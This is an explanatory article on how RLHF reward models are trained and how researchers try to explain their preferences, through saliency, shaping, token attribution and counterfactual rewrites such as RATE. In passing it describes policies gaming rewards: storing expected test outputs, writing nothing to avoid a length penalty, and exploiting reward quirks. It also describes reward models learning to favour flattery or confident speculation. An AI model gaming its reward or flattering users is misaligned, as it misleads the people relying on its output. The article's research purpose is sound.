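# Explaining the Reward Models Used in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback

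## What a reward model is and what it means to explain one

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single numerical score, which should be higher for answers people prefer. Developers use these scores to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People would take far too long to judge every answer a language model writes during training, so developers collect a limited number of human judgments, train the reward model on them, and then use it to score the language model's answers. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) credits a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues with popularising its present form.

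A reward model gives a score without a reason. Scores of 2.0 and 0.6 show which of two answers the model rates higher, but not whether accuracy, politeness or length made the difference. Explaining a reward model means giving that reason in words, examples or rules that a person can check and use.

RLHF is now one of several stages in training a language model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a sequence in which the model first imitates worked examples and then goes through preference training, where it mostly learns style and "subtle human preferences that are hard to quantify". A further stage uses reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

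### From human judgments to a trained model

RLHF starts from a language model that already follows instructions. Developers show a person two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. The two answers and the person's choice form a preference pair. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to respond to a professor's email about a late assignment. One answer recommends a polite acknowledgment with a reasonable explanation, and drafts the message. The other advises the student to say they were busy and let the professor deal with it. The person prefers the polite answer, but that answer is also longer and includes a message ready to send, and the label does not show how much each of these features mattered. The reward model's training set for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model whose training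 method became standard, covered about 33,000 prompts.

Next, the developers fit the reward model. They take a copy of the language model, remove the layer that predicts the next word, and put a reward head in its place: a single linear layer that turns the network's internal state at the end of the answer into a score. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The Bradley–Terry model, a rule from 1952, links scores to choices:

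$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any difference in score into a number between 0 and 1, and equal scores give 0.5. Zeng and colleagues describe one way to derive the rule, which assumes that each answer has a fixed worth plus some random noise and that the judge picks the answer with the higher total. The noise allows for people disagreeing and making mistakes.

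Training then adjusts the network's weights to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible. For a pair in which people preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the loss to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

If a reward model gives two answers scores of 2.0 and 0.6, the difference is 1.4. Since $\sigma(1.4)\approx 0.80$, the model predicts that about four people in five would choose the first answer. The loss is 0.22 if the labeller chose that answer and 1.62 if the labeller chose the other. In the second case, the gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference is about four times as large in magnitude.

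Adding 5 to both scores makes them 7.0 and 5.6, but the difference is still 1.4, so the probability, the loss and the training don't change. As Lambert notes, only differences matter. The constant could even vary from prompt to prompt, because the two answers in a pair always share a prompt. So a 7.0 on one question and a 3.0 on another do not, by themselves, mean that the first answer is better. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, deals with the arbitrary constant by shifting all scores before reinforcement learning so that answers written by its labellers average zero. In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) say that the lack of a fixed scale makes reward models harder to explain, since most explanation techniques assume that the output means something on its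 own. They therefore explain comparisons instead of scores.

In the last stage the reward model goes to work. The language model in training, now called the policy, writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers also charge the policy for drifting away from the model it started as, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

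$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's answer probabilities have moved, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The problem has an exact solution, which real training only approximates:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

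where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the starting model was equally likely to write either of the two answers above. With $\beta=1$, the ideal policy writes the first about four times as often as the second. With $\beta=0.1$ it does so about 1.2 million times as often, from exactly the same scores.

### A reward that a person can read

Classical reinforcement learning takes the reward as given rather than learning it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this is natural in a game, where a win earns a positive reward and a loss a negative one. Lambert uses the example of a thermostat that earns one point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target, and nothing otherwise.

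A closer comparison would be a hand-written reward for a model that writes code, such as one point for each test the program passes, minus 0.01 points for each word in the answer.

$$R = \text{tests passed} - 0.01 \times \text{words}$$

A reader can learn a lot from this line without running anything. Every hundred words lowers the score as much as one failed test, so a 300-word answer that passes all eight tests gets 5.0 and loses to a 150-word answer that passes seven and gets 5.5. The person who wrote the formula may not have wanted that, but can find it with simple arithmetic, and can change 0.01 to 0.001 knowing what the effect will be. The formula also omits readability, security and correct behaviour on inputs outside the tests. A reader can then predict how training might go wrong. A program that merely stores the expected outputs passes every test, and a policy that cannot pass any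 test gets its highest score by writing nothing.

Nobody can write such a formula for most of what users want from a chatbot, but almost anybody can say which of two replies they prefer. RLHF relies on these comparisons instead, so developers can no longer read their objective as a formula. In March 2026, Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI wrote in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* that reward models "can learn behaviors we do not fully understand". They are partly concerned with choices that look reasonable individually. A person may sensibly favour a confident, helpful-looking answer, but a network trained on many such choices can come to reward confidence even where the content is speculative. A bias is a consistent preference of this kind that people, on reflection, would not want rewarded.

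Developers need explanations to decide, before they spend heavily on reinforcement learning, whether to collect new data, retrain the reward model or add a second training signal. Outside auditors need them too. Casper and colleagues want companies to disclose details of their RLHF training so that auditors can hold them to account, but a disclosed reward model is of limited use to an auditor who cannot interpret it.

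### What there is to explain

"Why does the reward model do that?" can mean several different things, and an answer to one often doesn't answer the others.

A local explanation tells a developer why one answer beat the other in a single pair. Jiang and colleagues illustrate theirs with a prompt that asks for advice about a school exam. They had a language model rewrite the winning answer to be vaguer, and its score fell but it still won. When the rewrite encouraged cheating instead, it lost. For this pair, then, reducing harmlessness changed which answer won, while reducing helpfulness did not. Harmlessness and helpfulness are attributes, which are properties of an answer that a person can describe in words. A counterfactual rewrite changes one attribute while leaving the rest as unchanged as possible.

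The developer may instead want a global summary of which kinds of answer the reward model tends to score higher across many prompts. Jiang and colleagues build one by adding up the results of many local tests. An explanation of one comparison may not apply to others, since harmlessness may determine which answer to the exam question scores higher but have no bearing on a request for a soup recipe. Nor does a global summary necessarily explain a single comparison. A reward model that usually gives long answers higher scores may have scored this particular one higher for some other reason.

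Even a perfect description of a reward model's preference would not show how to correct it, because the remedy depends on where the preference came from. Suppose a reward model favours flattery. The labellers may have liked being flattered, in which case the developers need different instructions or different labellers. Or flattery may have appeared more often in answers that were better for other reasons, in which case the developers need to add training pairs that separate flattery from those other merits.

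Finally, people want to know what a policy trained on these scores will do. The reward alone cannot settle this, because the solution formula above also depends on the starting model and $\beta$. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that even a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can train a policy extremely slowly if it gives nearly the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to write. The minimum time needed for a given improvement grows as the variance of the scores over the policy's own answers to the power $-1/3$, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles the minimum time. Because this variance depends on which answers the policy writes, the same reward model can work well for one language model and badly for another. Experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with the theory.

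A case OpenAI described in April 2026 shows how much these questions can differ. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". OpenAI compared training outputs for the same tasks with and without creature words, and found that the reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. This global fact about the reward was useful because OpenAI could then remove the signal, but it would not have been enough to predict the outcome. Use of "goblin" also rose, at nearly the same relative rate, in answers without the Nerdy prompt, where that reward never applied. OpenAI attributes this to transfer from the personality training,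 and suggests that reusing the model's own outputs as training examples reinforced the habit.

### Three standards for an explanation

Whatever the question, an explanation can be good or bad in three respects.

It should be understandable: its intended reader should be able to grasp what it claims.

It should also be faithful, meaning that it names what actually changes the score. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They imagine a judge who relies on a persuasive but false account of how a program predicts reoffending, and suggest that this may be the worst case. In their view, people cannot assess faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who could would already understand the model. They also treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since every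 explanation simplifies. With a reward model, it can at least be tested directly. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this by adding the named behaviour to the losing answer, which should raise its score, and removing it from the winning answer, which should lower its score.

And it should be efficient to generalise. Someone who has the explanation should predict the reward model's choices on new cases better than someone who lacks it, and the gain should be large for the explanation's length and the effort of using it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, supply a measure of the gain:

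$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

Here Acc is the share of new cases that an observer predicts correctly, with or without the explanation. If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the explanation has achieved 30% of the possible improvement. In the study, 18 language models explained their own yes-or-no decisions, and other language models acted as observers. The gains ranged from 11% to 37%. None of the 18 was a reward model. The measure also covers only part of the standard, because it does not penalize length. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a similar before-and-after test that includes human users.

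A toy reward model that only counts words, at 0.01 points each, shows how the standards differ. It gives 2.0 points to a 200-word answer and 0.6 to a 60-word one.

A good explanation of a reward model is readable and true, and it spares the reader from having to work out the pattern. "Each extra word adds 0.01 points" meets all three criteria. "The first answer is clearer and more helpful" is easy to understand but false, because trimming that answer to 60 words without losing any clarity lowers its score to 0.6. A printout of every weight and intermediate calculation is exact, but nobody can read it. A list of ten thousand past comparisons, each with its word counts and its winner, is readable and true but leaves the reader to find the pattern.

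A harder case is the explanation "it prefers bullet points". Suppose the reward model actually favours longer answers, and answers with bullet points tend to be longer. The explanation will then predict most new comparisons correctly, even though adding bullets without adding words doesn't change the score. Mayne and colleagues define a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict behaviour on related inputs, so this one would pass on ordinary inputs. They accept that the result depends on which inputs the tester picks. That choice matters especially for a reward model, because reinforcement learning moves the policy towards whatever scores well, which here could be pages of unbroken prose.

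## Why a learned reward is harder to explain than a hand-written one

The coding reward in the previous section, one point per passed test minus 0.01 per word, is easy to read because its author chose and named the terms and set their weights. A reward model also computes its final score as a weighted sum, but nobody chose or named its terms.

### Terms without names

The reward head multiplies every number in the network's internal state by a weight and adds up the results. If $\phi(x,y)$ is the internal state and $\eta$ the list of weights, then, apart from a possible constant,

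$$r(x,y)=\eta^\top\phi(x,y)=\sum_i \eta_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

The coding reward has the same form, but only two terms. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) reports that $\phi$ has 4,096 terms in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA and 8,192 in the 70-billion-parameter version. Training adjusts the billions of parameters that compute these terms until the weighted sum predicts the labels. Nothing in the loss requires one term to track accuracy and another to track length. The individual weights have no fixed meaning either, because rotating the vectors $\phi$ and $\eta$ in the same way would change the individual terms and weights but leave every score the same.

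A reward model has no single number, like the 0.01 in the coding reward, that a developer could lower to change how it treats length, because that may depend on thousands of parameters that also affect how it treats everything else. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports that a reward model can also inherit irrelevant signals from the language model it started as, so some of what it uses may have nothing to do with the labels.

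### No fixed list of inputs

A hand-written reward for a thermostat depends on one temperature, so an explanation can start from that input and report how much it affects the reward. A reward model can take any text as input, and attributes such as accuracy and politeness are not separate inputs. Whoever explains the model has to think of each attribute, define it and find a way to measure it, so the explanation can miss the attribute that matters because nobody thought of it.

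The only ready-made list is the list of tokens, the words and pieces of words that the network processes. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, define a token's influence as the fall in the score when a meaningless "null" token replaces it:

$$I_i = R(E)-R(E_{i\leftarrow\varnothing})\;\approx\;\nabla_{e_i}R(E)^\top(e_i-e_\varnothing)$$

Here $E$ is the sequence of vectors that represent the tokens, and $e_i$ is the vector for token $i$. The exact version requires running the reward model separately for every token. The approximation on the right uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes as each vector changes. One forward and one backward pass compute the gradient for all tokens.

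Wu and colleagues use these influences to train models rather than to explain rewards to people. They take a model that scores each step of a worked solution and give more of each step's score to the tokens that influenced it most. A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model trained this way solved 40.3% of the problems in a 2024 competition set, compared with 28.8% when it was rewarded only for the final answer. Because the influences can be noisy, they keep the original step score as a baseline.

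A list of influential tokens can miss attributes that belong to the answer as a whole, such as its length or whether its argument is consistent. For example, if a reward model only counts tokens, replacing one token with a null token leaves the count unchanged. Every token therefore has an influence of zero, even though length determines every score.

Explaining a reward model's preferences by what the answers mean, rather than by their tokens, doesn't fully solve the problem. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes cases where rewording an answer without changing its meaning reverses the model's preference. In these cases, an explanation based only on meaning will be wrong about at least one of the two wordings.

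### Many rewards fit the same preferences

Developers know which function they are using when they write a reward by hand, but preference data are consistent with many functions. Some of these functions differ only by a constant for each prompt, $C(x)$, and that difference is harmless. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that rewards differing only by $C(x)$ also lead to the same optimal policy. In the formula for that policy, the extra factor $e^{C(x)/\beta}$ multiplies every answer's weight equally, so the normalizing term $Z(x)$ cancels it.

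If every answer in a training set contains one specific fact per 20 words, a reward model that gives 0.01 points per word and another that gives 0.2 points per fact will give each answer the same score.

| Answer | Words | Facts | Length model | Detail model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, long | 200 | 10 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Training, short | 60 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| New, padded | 300 | 4 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
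| New, dense | 80 | 10 | 0.8 | 2.0 |

The two models' scores match on every training answer, so their loss and accuracy are the same, and a million more pairs of the same kind would not distinguish them. On the new pair, the length model predicts that 90% of people would choose the padded answer, while the detail model predicts that 77% would choose the dense one. A third model, which gives 0.6 points per fact and subtracts 0.02 per word, also matches the training scores exactly. So the training data don't even determine whether extra words raise or lower the score.

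To explain such a reward model, researchers have to test the trained network on answers that are long but not detailed, or short but detailed. They can't explain it by studying its training data or its accuracy.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what different kinds of data could reveal about a reward in unlimited amounts. Inconsistent choices are useful if the inconsistency follows a known rule such as the Bradley–Terry model. Under that model, if people choose one answer 80% of the time, the score difference must be about 1.4, and if they choose it 99% of the time, about 4.6. Perfectly consistent choices would reveal only the order of the answers. With enough repeated comparisons of every pair of answers to a prompt, only the harmless constant added to all their scores would remain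 unknown. But real datasets contain a tiny fraction of the possible pairs, usually with few judgments on each. A more flexible reward model can also add ambiguity. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that if a model predicts both a mean and a spread for each answer, multiplying all the means and spreads by the same factor changes none of its predicted preferences.

Real reward models diverge much as the two in the table do. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, varying only the random seeds for pretraining and fine-tuning. On unseen comparisons of Reddit summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 new answers, their picks differed more than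 half the time. Some of these differences may have been minor, since some of the 16 answers may have been nearly tied. Still, reward models with other pretraining seeds scored the picks markedly lower than the model that had chosen them, and reinforcement learning against one reward model reduced agreement further.

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) found similar disagreement among ten reward models trained on the same data, and showed that constant offsets were not the whole cause. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) also reported large differences between similarly trained models. An explanation therefore applies to one trained network, and developers who retrain it with a new seed have to check the explanation again.

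### Labels from people who disagree

Someone who writes a reward by hand can say what each term is for. A learned reward is fitted to preference labels from many people, who often disagree. Casper and colleagues cite agreement rates of 63% to 77% in three major projects, including agreement among labellers and between labellers and researchers. Standard training treats the disagreement as noise. If a reward model predicts that 67% of people will prefer an answer, everyone may mildly favour it, or two-thirds may firmly favour it while one-third firmly oppose it. The score difference is the same in both cases.

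Sometimes no set of scores can represent the labels. Suppose three equally large groups of labellers rank a brief answer, a thorough answer and a friendly answer as follows:

- brief, thorough, friendly
- thorough, friendly, brief
- friendly, brief, thorough

Suppose every labeller has a clear favourite among three answers, but two-thirds prefer the brief answer to the thorough one, two-thirds prefer the thorough answer to the friendly one, and two-thirds prefer the friendly answer to the brief one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each of these majorities requires a score difference of $\ln 2\approx0.69$. The differences around the cycle must sum to zero, but these sum to 2.08. The best fit gives all three answers the same score. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) point out in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that pooled judgments can form such cycles, so that no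 scalar reward fits every comparison. How the votes add up then explains the equal scores, but no labeller's reasons do.

Labels also depend on what people notice. Casper and colleagues give an example with two kinds of answer. Labellers always value the first kind at 1. They value the second at 10 when they recognise its merit, which happens 40% of the time, and at 0 when they overlook it. The second kind is worth 4 on average, but it loses 60% of comparisons, so a reward model trained on these choices will score it lower. A faithful explanation of the model has to include this preference for obvious merit, even though no labeller would endorse it as a criterion.

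### Preferences that depend on the prompt

The coding reward subtracts 0.01 per word whatever the task. A reward model's score depends on the prompt and answer together, so the same attribute can raise the score in one place and lower it in another. Bullet points might add a point to a recipe and take a point off a letter of condolence. Across equal numbers of both, the average effect is zero, which would wrongly suggest that bullet points don't matter even though they change every score. Averaging recipes and letters separately would reveal both effects, but only someone who already suspected that the distinction mattered would know to do it.

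Some reward models have this dependence by design. ArmoRM, an open model, scores 19 objectives and combines the scores with weights that change with the prompt. It therefore has no single list of reward-head weights in the usual sense. *reward-lens*, a software library for analysing reward models, uses an average over the 19 objectives instead (Nadaf, 2026). The same kind of dependence can arise inside the network of an ordinary reward model, which has no list of objectives that would reveal it.

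### Early attempts to read a learned reward

Researchers encountered several of these problems in games before they worked on chatbots. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) believed they were the first to apply neural-network interpretability methods to rewards. They used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that the output is most sensitive to, and then tested the resulting guesses on inputs they made by hand.

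Michaud and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward in a small grid world, where an agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal square and its image then covers the goal. The network received pictures of the grid before and after each move. Both are needed to calculate the reward correctly, because the first shows where the goal is and the second shows whether the agent now covers it. However, a saliency map showed that the network depended almost entirely on the second picture. The researchers guessed that it had learned to output 0 if a goal is visible and 1 if none is. When they removed the goal altogether, the output was close to 1. When they added a second goal while the agent covered the first, the output was close to 0, although the correct reward was 1.

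In the Atari game Seaquest, the most salient region was the score display. The network could predict the reward by checking whether the digits changed. In Breakout, it relied on the ball instead, because the score display updates one step too late to help.

The maps were much less useful for predicting behaviour. In a grid with two goals, the learned reward gave badly wrong values, yet a policy trained on it did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. In Seaquest, hiding the score made the learned reward far noisier, but a policy trained on it still scored 540 points, against 934 for one trained on the true reward. With the score visible, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 712 and the one trained on the true reward scored 1,746. Michaud and colleagues concluded that standard methods treat every change in output as important, although many changes in a reward make no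 difference to the best policy.

Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, turned this observation into a method: before looking at a reward, convert it into the simplest reward that has the same optimal policy. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant preserves the optimal policy in an ordinary game. So does potential shaping, which assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to each state and adds the discounted change in that number to the reward for each move:

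$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

The discount $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose there is no discounting, the goal is three steps down a corridor and worth 1 point, and $\Phi$ is minus the distance to the goal. Each step forward then earns an extra point and each step back loses one, so a direct walk earns 1, 1 and 2 instead of 0, 0 and 1. An agent that wanders loses a point for each backward step and regains it on the way back, so every route to the goal gains exactly 3 extra points. That total depends only on $\Phi$ at the start, which the agent cannot influence, so the best route stays the same. But a reader now sees a number on every move instead of a single reward at the goal.

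Jenner and Gleave's method runs this process in reverse. It uses a small network to search for the $\Phi$ that makes the reward closest to zero on most moves, or that makes it change least from one move to the next. When they obscured hand-written rewards with shaping, the method recovered something close to the originals. Rewards learned from simulated preferences in the same grid still looked very noisy afterwards. In a simple driving task, the method made learned rewards much clearer but did not remove all the noise. Jenner and Gleave suggest that the remaining noise showed real errors in the learned rewards, because the method had removed the noise-like patterns from shaped versions of the true reward.

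### Does the idea carry over to text?

Potential shaping still applies here, but it simplifies the reward much less. If we treat writing an answer as a single step from the prompt to a finished text, and give the finished text zero potential, shaping reduces to $r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\Phi(x)$. This only subtracts a constant for each prompt, which doesn't affect how answers to the same prompt compare. The length and detail models differ by $0.01\times\text{words}-0.2\times\text{facts}$, which varies between answers to the same prompt, so no choice of $\Phi$ turns one into the other or makes either easier to read.

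Multiplying all scores by a constant now changes the ideal policy, because RLHF penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point. Multiplying them by 10 has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by 10, which in the earlier example changed a ratio of four to one into 1.2 million to one.

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) also treats each token as a move, so the state is the text so far and the reward model's score arrives only at the last token. Shaping can spread that score over earlier tokens without changing the best policy. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) spreads it according to the reward model's attention weights, which govern how much the network draws on each token. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (Koo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses LIME and SHAP,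 two methods that hide different sets of tokens and fit a simple additive formula to the resulting scores. *SCAR* (2025) uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among contributors. All three shaping papers offer proofs that the best policy stays the same.

These methods split the single number a reward model gives at the end of a response into many numbers to make learning easier, whereas Jenner and Gleave's preprocessing tries to leave a human reader with as few numbers as possible. On a helpfulness dataset, Koo and colleagues found that policies trained with LIME rewards beat the starting model in 54% of comparisons, against 49% with the ordinary reward. They did not test whether the token scores helped anyone understand the reward model.

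A modest form of preprocessing would still be useful. The constant can be chosen so that

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log Z(x)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

which is the version that *Direct Preference Optimization* relies on. With $\beta=1$, a score of 1.4 now means that the ideal policy writes this answer about four times as often as the starting model does. The number has a meaning across prompts, although $Z(x)$ is expensive to estimate because it sums over every possible answer. The reader still doesn't know whether the answer earned its 1.4 through length or detail.

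### The case for the other side

A reader can reliably learn from a hand-written reward what earns points, but not what an agent will do to earn them. As Michaud and colleagues point out, such a reward may ignore something its users care about, or contain a quirk that an agent can exploit. The coding reward has both faults. It is also less readable than it looks, because "tests passed" is a short name for a test suite that may run to thousands of lines. Jenner and Gleave's shaped rewards show that even an exact formula can be hard to interpret once its author adds terms to speed up learning.

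Nadaf argues that reward models are in some ways easier to analyse than language models that generate text. A text generator produces a probability for each of some 50,000 possible next tokens, while a reward model produces one number. Preference pairs let an analyst compare what happens inside the network for a winning and a losing answer. The reward head identifies the direction in the network's activations that determines the score. Because each layer adds its output to a running total, the final score splits exactly into one contribution per component, plus a constant. These properties help, but the contributions do not establish what causes the score. In Nadaf's own tests, their sizes did not predict which components changed the score when he swapped them.

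Michaud and colleagues also argue that goals can be simpler than the means of reaching them. A passenger on the way to the airport may be unable to predict any of the driver's turns, but can predict where the car will end up. The researchers expect this difference in complexity to grow as AI systems become more capable while human objectives stay about as complicated as they are.

Both arguments are about how reward models compare with policies or text generators, so they are compatible with the claim that a learned reward is harder to explain than a hand-written one. The second is also about the goal people intended, which may differ from what a network learned. The grid experiment gives some reason for optimism because the wrong rule the network had learned could be stated in one sentence. Michaud and colleagues found it by guessing from a picture and then moving goal squares around. With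 text, the investigator has to guess which attribute matters and then rewrite the text so that only that attribute changes.

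## Explaining a single comparison by rewriting the answers

A developer may suspect that an answer scored well because of its friendly tone. They can test this directly by rewriting the answer in a neutral tone, changing nothing else, and scoring it again. If the score falls from 2.0 to 1.6, the friendly tone added 0.4 points to that answer's score. The test needs only the reward model's scores, so it works even when the developer cannot see the network's weights.

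A cheaper test would sort existing answers into friendly and neutral ones and compare their average scores. But friendly answers may also be longer or less carefully spelled, and the difference between the averages would include all of that. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, therefore define an attribute's influence as the average effect of changing it within the same answer:

$$\text{ATE}=\mathbb{E}\big[R(X,Y(1))-R(X,Y(0))\big]$$

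$R$ is the reward model's score, $X$ is a prompt, $Y(1)$ is an answer with the attribute, and $Y(0)$ is the same answer without it. The average can cover a chosen set of prompts and answers, only the answers that originally had the attribute, or only those that lacked it. The last two averages may differ, because removing a friendly tone from some answers may lower their scores more than adding it to others raises theirs.

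### What else a rewrite changes

A dataset contains only one of the two versions of each answer, so someone has to write the other, and nobody can do this exactly. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which uses rewritten answers to train reward models, calls ideal textual counterfactuals "intractable" and uses a language model's approximations instead. When Reber and colleagues told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to change one attribute and nothing else, it nearly always corrected typos as well.

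The scores in the next table are invented. The imaginary reward model adds 0.4 points for a friendly tone and subtracts 0.8 for typos. The language model that rewrites the answers corrects every typo.

| Answer | Original | Tone switched | Tone switched back |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: friendly, with typos | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| B: friendly, with typos | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C: neutral, no typos | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
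| D: neutral, no typos | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

The original friendly answers average 1.1 and the neutral ones 1.5, so friendliness seems to lower the score by 0.4 points. Comparing each original with its first rewrite gives an effect of −0.4 for A and B, where the corrected typos outweigh the lost friendliness, and +0.4 for C and D, so the average is zero. Comparing the last two columns gives the true effect, +0.4 in every row.

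That last comparison is the RATE method. It drops the original score and compares two texts that have both been through the rewriting model. If $\text{Re}(y,w)$ is a rewrite of $y$ that sets the attribute to $w$ (1 for present, 0 for absent), the estimated effect for one answer is

$$\delta=\begin{cases}R\big(x,\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)\big)-R\big(x,\text{Re}(y,0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ has the attribute}\\[4pt] R\big(x,\text{Re}(y,1)\big)-R\big(x,\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,1),0)\big) & \text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

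Side effects common to both rewrites cancel. Reber and colleagues prove that the average of $\delta$ is unbiased if the side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and their contribution to the score does not depend on the attribute. The first condition fails if the rewriting model adds examples whenever it makes an answer more helpful and deletes them whenever it makes one less helpful. The two texts would then differ in both helpfulness and examples, and a second rewrite could not separate their effects. The second condition fails if typos lower the score of a formal answer more than that of a friendly one.

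To test the method on a case where they knew the right answer, the researchers added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel. A review's first letter should not affect a reward model's score. One review, with typos in 30% of its words, scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it also fixed the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. A second rewrite restored the vowel, and the score did not change. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would attribute a loss of 2 points to the vowel, while comparing the two rewrites shows no effect. Across the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate and the simple difference in averages moved further from zero as the researchers added more typos, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

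Using RATE on several open reward models, Reber and colleagues also found much smaller effects of length than simple averages gave, and they suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of the simpler measure. One of their samples gives a reason for caution. A short answer about the advantages of solid-state drives scored 0.134. GPT-4o lengthened it, which raised the score to 0.174, and then shortened it again, which lowered the score only to 0.163. The estimated effect of length is therefore 0.040 with the single rewrite and 0.010 with the double rewrite. But the shortened version still explains a point that the original only listed. If GPT-4o only partly reversed the lengthening, the two rewrites differ less in length than they should, and the estimate will be too small.

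Some attributes don't apply to every text. When GPT-4o had to switch the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then switch it back, it ended up asking about clothes that were "annoyingly the same size".

Another approach is to check each rewrite and discard those that change too much besides the target concept. Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) do this in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* for language models that classify or judge text. The model labels a set of concepts in the text before and after each rewrite, and the researchers reject the rewrite if more than one or two concepts other than the target have changed. This check misses unwanted changes in concepts outside that set.

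A targeted edit can change a model's output just by changing the wording, so its effect needs a baseline. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed its answer in 14.1%. They recommend comparing every targeted edit with a paraphrase that alters about as many tokens. They did not study reward models, but the advice matters at least as much for them, because almost any edit changes a numerical score slightly.

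An effect that survives these checks may still not be a bias, since people may share the preference. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used double rewrites to make pairs that differed mainly in length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature. Four reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the jargon and vagueness pairs, but on only about 15% of the list-formatting pairs, because people mostly shared the models' preference for lists.

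### Which edits reverse the verdict

RATE measures an average. A developer looking at one surprising verdict needs to know what would have changed it.

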